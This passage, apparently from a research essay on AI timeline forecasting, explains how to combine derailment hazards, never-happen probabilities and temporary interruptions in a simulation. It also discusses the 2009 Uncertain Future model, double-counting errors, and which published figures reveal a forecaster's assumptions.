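For a gamma baseline with shape 2, the never-share median is (1 + λm/2) times the derailment median, where λ is the derailment hazard and m is the baseline mean. The ratio is 1.04 for the 4-year baseline, 1.1 for the shared example and 1.4 for the 40-year baseline.

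On the 40-year baseline, raising the hazard from 2% to 2.1% a year would leave neither method with a median.

### One simulation for all the methods

A forecaster doesn't have to choose only one method. A simulation can include an AI that is impossible, interruptions that end and interruptions that don't. Take the shared example with a 5% chance that AI is impossible and interruptions at a rate of 2.5% per year of work, one in five of which is permanent. Each simulated future then works as follows:

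1. Draw whether AI is possible. In 5% of runs it isn't, so record "impossible" and start the next run.
2. Draw the amount of work needed from the baseline, in years of uninterrupted progress.
3. Draw the time until the next interruption. If the remaining work takes less time than that, AI arrives, so record the date and start the next run.
4. Otherwise, move the calendar and the work total forward to the interruption and draw its type. If it is permanent, record "derailed" and start the next run. If it is temporary, move only the calendar forward by five years and return to step 3.

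After many runs, the forecaster counts the arrivals up to each date. They label the remaining runs "not by the horizon", but should also record the reason for each one.

Suppose one run draws 12 years of work and a temporary interruption after seven years. Work resumes in year 12 with five years still to do, so AI arrives in year 17 unless another interruption comes first.

Step 4 can also include other assumptions from earlier sections. Drawing the length of each interruption from a distribution gives the delays a tail. If an interruption destroys some of the work, the run subtracts the lost work from the total. If companies keep installing chips during a pause, the run speeds up the work that follows.

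With 10,000 runs, an estimate of a probability near 50% is usually accurate to within one percentage point. Rare outcomes, such as a wait of more than a century, need many more runs. This example is simple enough to calculate exactly. The next table also shows the results when we leave out one part at a time.

| | By year 10 | By year 20 | Ever | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 51% | 80% | 90% | 9.8 |
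| AI certainly possible | 53% | 84% | 95% | 9.3 |
| No permanent interruptions | 52% | 83% | 95% | 9.6 |
| No temporary interruptions | 55% | 83% | 90% | 9.0 |

Removing either the permanent interruptions or the temporary ones, which are four times as common, raises the chance of arrival by year 20 to 83%. Only removing the permanent ones raises the eventual chance of arrival.

With a 20-year horizon, the full simulation gives no arrival date for 20% of futures. About 11 percentage points are later arrivals, 5 are futures in which AI is impossible, and a little under 5 are derailments. A forecaster who has recorded why each future has no date can publish this breakdown, so that readers can tell what the probability beyond the horizon includes.

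Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how a timeline changes under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. A forecaster can answer these questions with a simulation like this one by changing one input and running it again.

The forecaster must also decide whether a permanent derailment can happen during a temporary pause. In the algorithm above it can't. If it could, the eventual chance of arrival would fall only from 90.4% to 90.0%, because pauses take up little of the total time. The effect is smaller still if compute grows during the pause. Gan shows that, with a constant hazard, a pause adds risk in proportion to the delay it causes rather than its length. A 12-month pause that delays AI by 5.2 months therefore adds only 5.2 months of exposure to the hazard.

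### A published model that combined several methods

The closest published match dates from 2009, well before the current debate. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application that turned a user's beliefs into a timeline for human-level AI up to 2070. They called it an early attempt at a single, combined model. Users estimated whether AI is possible in principle, how long it would take under business as usual, what happens if a catastrophe interrupts research, and what happens if better brains speed research up (The Uncertain Future, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*).

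The first is a never-share, which The Uncertain Future's *A5 Math* compares to gods who roll dice before history starts and secretly decide whether AI is possible.

The Uncertain Future's *A8 Math* gives catastrophes a yearly hazard of uncertain size. Each possible world has a fixed "disaster-proneness", so a world that is unusually prone to nuclear war in 2010 is still unusually prone in 2070, although users can make the typical risk rise or fall over time. The hazard follows a lognormal distribution across worlds. If its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, a world one standard deviation above average has 2.7 times the typical hazard.

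The Uncertain Future's *A9 Math* also separates work from calendar time, as the simulation above does, by counting progress in "research years". If smarter scientists produce ten extra years' worth of progress by 2050, an AI due in 2060 arrives in 2050. Research years could also accumulate more slowly, or stop accumulating, after a disaster, but the calculation includes only speed-ups.

The final graph is easy to misread because it shows the chance that either a disaster or AI has ended business as usual. The Uncertain Future's *A10 Math* adds the two probabilities and subtracts their product, so that futures with both count only once. In the shared example with a 2% disaster hazard, this gives 67% by year 10, made up of a 53% chance that AI comes first and a 13% chance that a disaster does (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). If the hazard were 5%, the combined figure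 would rise to 75%, but the chance that AI arrives by year 10 without an earlier disaster would fall to 46%.

The documentation for The Uncertain Future also doesn't make clear how long a disaster lasts. One page defines a major nuclear war as one big enough to "seriously set back" science, while another describes catastrophes that halt progress. An overview says users' catastrophe estimates can change the AI curve, but the published formulas don't include a step that does this.

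More recent models usually combine fewer methods. Davidson's model includes a chance of no arrival but no separate hazard for wars or bans. Gan's models include a hazard and a pause, but the main scenario assumes a single 18-month path that starts with automated coding. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the same period are much less certain, with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, according to Gan. A full timeline simulation would also have to sample the length of this path.

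### Counting the same risk twice

A forecaster who combines methods can easily count the same risk twice. For example, they might calculate that a 2% derailment hazard prevents AI in 17.4% of futures, enter 17.4% as the never-share, and then also run the simulation with the 2% hazard.

| | By year 10 | Median (years) | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard only | 53% | 9.3 | 83% |
| Never-share only | 49% | 10.2 | 83% |
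| Both, for the same risk | 44% | 11.8 | 68% |

Compared with the hazard alone, the mistake raises the chance of no arrival from 17% to 32% and moves the median by 2.5 years, which is more than the hazard itself moved the baseline median.

The forecaster can avoid it by deciding what the never-share covers. Suppose the total chance of no arrival is still 17.4%, but 10 points of that are the chance that AI is impossible. The remaining 7.4 points then correspond to a derailment hazard of only about 0.9% a year.

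A baseline may also include interruptions already. If its author has added a 20% chance of a five-year delay and a reader adds the same delay again, the chance of arrival by year 10 comes out at 46% instead of 53%. A reader can make the same mistake with survey answers if the question, like the one about automating every job, didn't tell respondents to assume that nothing disrupts science.

Past interruptions can cause the same problem. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that AI is progressing about 70–90% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. If pauses or shortages caused part of the shortfall, a forecaster who slows the baseline to match has already allowed for similar interruptions in the future, and adding them again as delays would count them twice.

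The opposite error is to treat a shared risk as two independent ones. The Uncertain Future has two routes to AI, one that copies the brain and one that doesn't, and its *A6 Math* assumes they are independent. But if AI is impossible in principle, both routes fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is impossible, and that otherwise each route would eventually succeed. The chance of AI is then 90%, but treating the routes as independent gives 99%, which cuts the chance of no arrival from 10% to 1%. A model can avoid this by using a single random draw to decide whether AI is possible before simulating either route.

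Forecasters can roughly check their answer by also estimating the final result directly. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that if someone's impression of the whole differs wildly from what their estimates of the parts imply, at least one of them is wrong. A forecaster who is confident that AI has at least an 80% chance of ever arriving should look for the reason that a result of 68% is too low.

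### When fast progress makes interruptions more likely

The methods have so far assumed that the risk of an interruption in any given year doesn't depend on how fast AI is progressing, but there are good reasons to doubt that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make a war between great powers more likely. In the scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments act to delay it by ten years.

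The dependence can also go the other way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a world on track for transformative AGI to face higher risks from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, but a lower risk from natural pandemics. A forecaster may therefore need a different assumption for each cause.

The table below shows how much this matters by keeping the total chance of derailment in the shared example at 17.4% and changing only which futures it affects. A future is fast if AI needs less than the median of 8.4 years of work, and slow otherwise. In the first row, derailment prevents AI in 30% of slow futures and 4.8% of fast ones. The last row reverses these figures.

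| Where the 17.4% falls | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 | Median (years) | Mean if AI arrives (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on slow futures | 25% | 54% | 76% | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Constant 2% a year | 25% | 53% | 77% | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| On all futures equally (never-share) | 22% | 49% | 75% | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Mostly on fast futures | 18% | 44% | 74% | 11.3 | 10.8 |

The chance of eventual arrival is the same in every row, but the median arrival date varies by more than two years. If fast progress provokes wars or bans, neither a constant hazard nor a fixed probability of no arrival lowers the chance of early arrival enough. Derailment can then make the average successful arrival later than in the baseline, whereas a constant hazard makes it earlier.

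For fast futures to be riskier overall, as in the last row, the yearly hazard must rise more than proportionally with the speed of progress. Suppose a ten-year path has a hazard of 2% a year, for a total risk of 18%. If progress is twice as fast and the hazard doubles to 4%, the path takes five years and the total risk is still 18%. If the hazard rises to 8% instead, the five-year path has a 33% chance of derailment.

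This gives a more general way to relate the derailment hazard and the never-share. In the hazard model of Gan, a share ω of the danger builds up with time and the rest builds up with progress. If progress is evenly slower, so that the path takes k times as long, and safety knowledge stays the same, the accumulated hazard is multiplied by

ωk + 1 − ω

A constant derailment hazard corresponds to an ω of 1 and a never-share to an ω of 0. A forecaster who believes in a mixture of the two can use both methods without double-counting. In the shared example, combining a 1% yearly hazard with an 8.9% never-share gives an 82.6% chance of arrival and a median of 9.7 years.

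A forecaster could estimate the dependence by asking how likely a ban would be if AGI looked two years away, and how likely it would be if AGI looked 20 years away. The forecaster can't tell which row of the table applies from a single estimate of the chance of a ban this century.

### Which figures reveal which assumptions

A reader who knows the baseline can often work out which method a forecaster used, provided the forecaster publishes more than a median.

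| Published figure | Assumption it reveals | In the shared example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI ever arrives | Whether any interruption is permanent | 83% with derailment or a never-share, 100% with delays |
| Chance of arrival by an early date | Whether interruptions affect AI that is almost finished | 25% by year 5 with yearly hazards, 21–22% with a one-off delay or a never-share |
| Median among futures in which AI arrives | Whether permanent interruptions prevent mainly late arrivals | 7.6 years with derailment, 8.4 with a never-share |
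| Chance of no arrival by year 100, if AI is certain eventually | How long the longest delays last | 1 in 18 million with fixed delays, 1 in 2,000 with a power law |
| Chance of arrival in the last year before the horizon, if AI hasn't arrived yet | Whether the forecaster rescaled the curve | 15% in the baseline, 100% after rescaling |

The first two figures are enough to distinguish the four interruption rows of the opening table. The tail matters most to readers who want to know how much of a forecast depends on politics. In *My AI Opinions*, for instance, regulation accounts for almost all of the chance that AGI will take more than ten years to spread through the economy, but the median time would hardly reflect this.

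This only works if the forecaster publishes the baseline. Suppose one forecaster uses the shared example with a never-share of 17.4%. Another thinks AI needs 11 years of work on average, with the same gamma shape, and faces a derailment hazard of 1.8% a year. Both forecasts give the same probability of arrival by every date, levelling off at 82.6%. Without the baselines, a reader couldn't tell that the first forecaster thinks AI is easier to build but may never come for reasons unrelated to time, while the second thinks it is harder to build and could be derailed in any year before it arrives.
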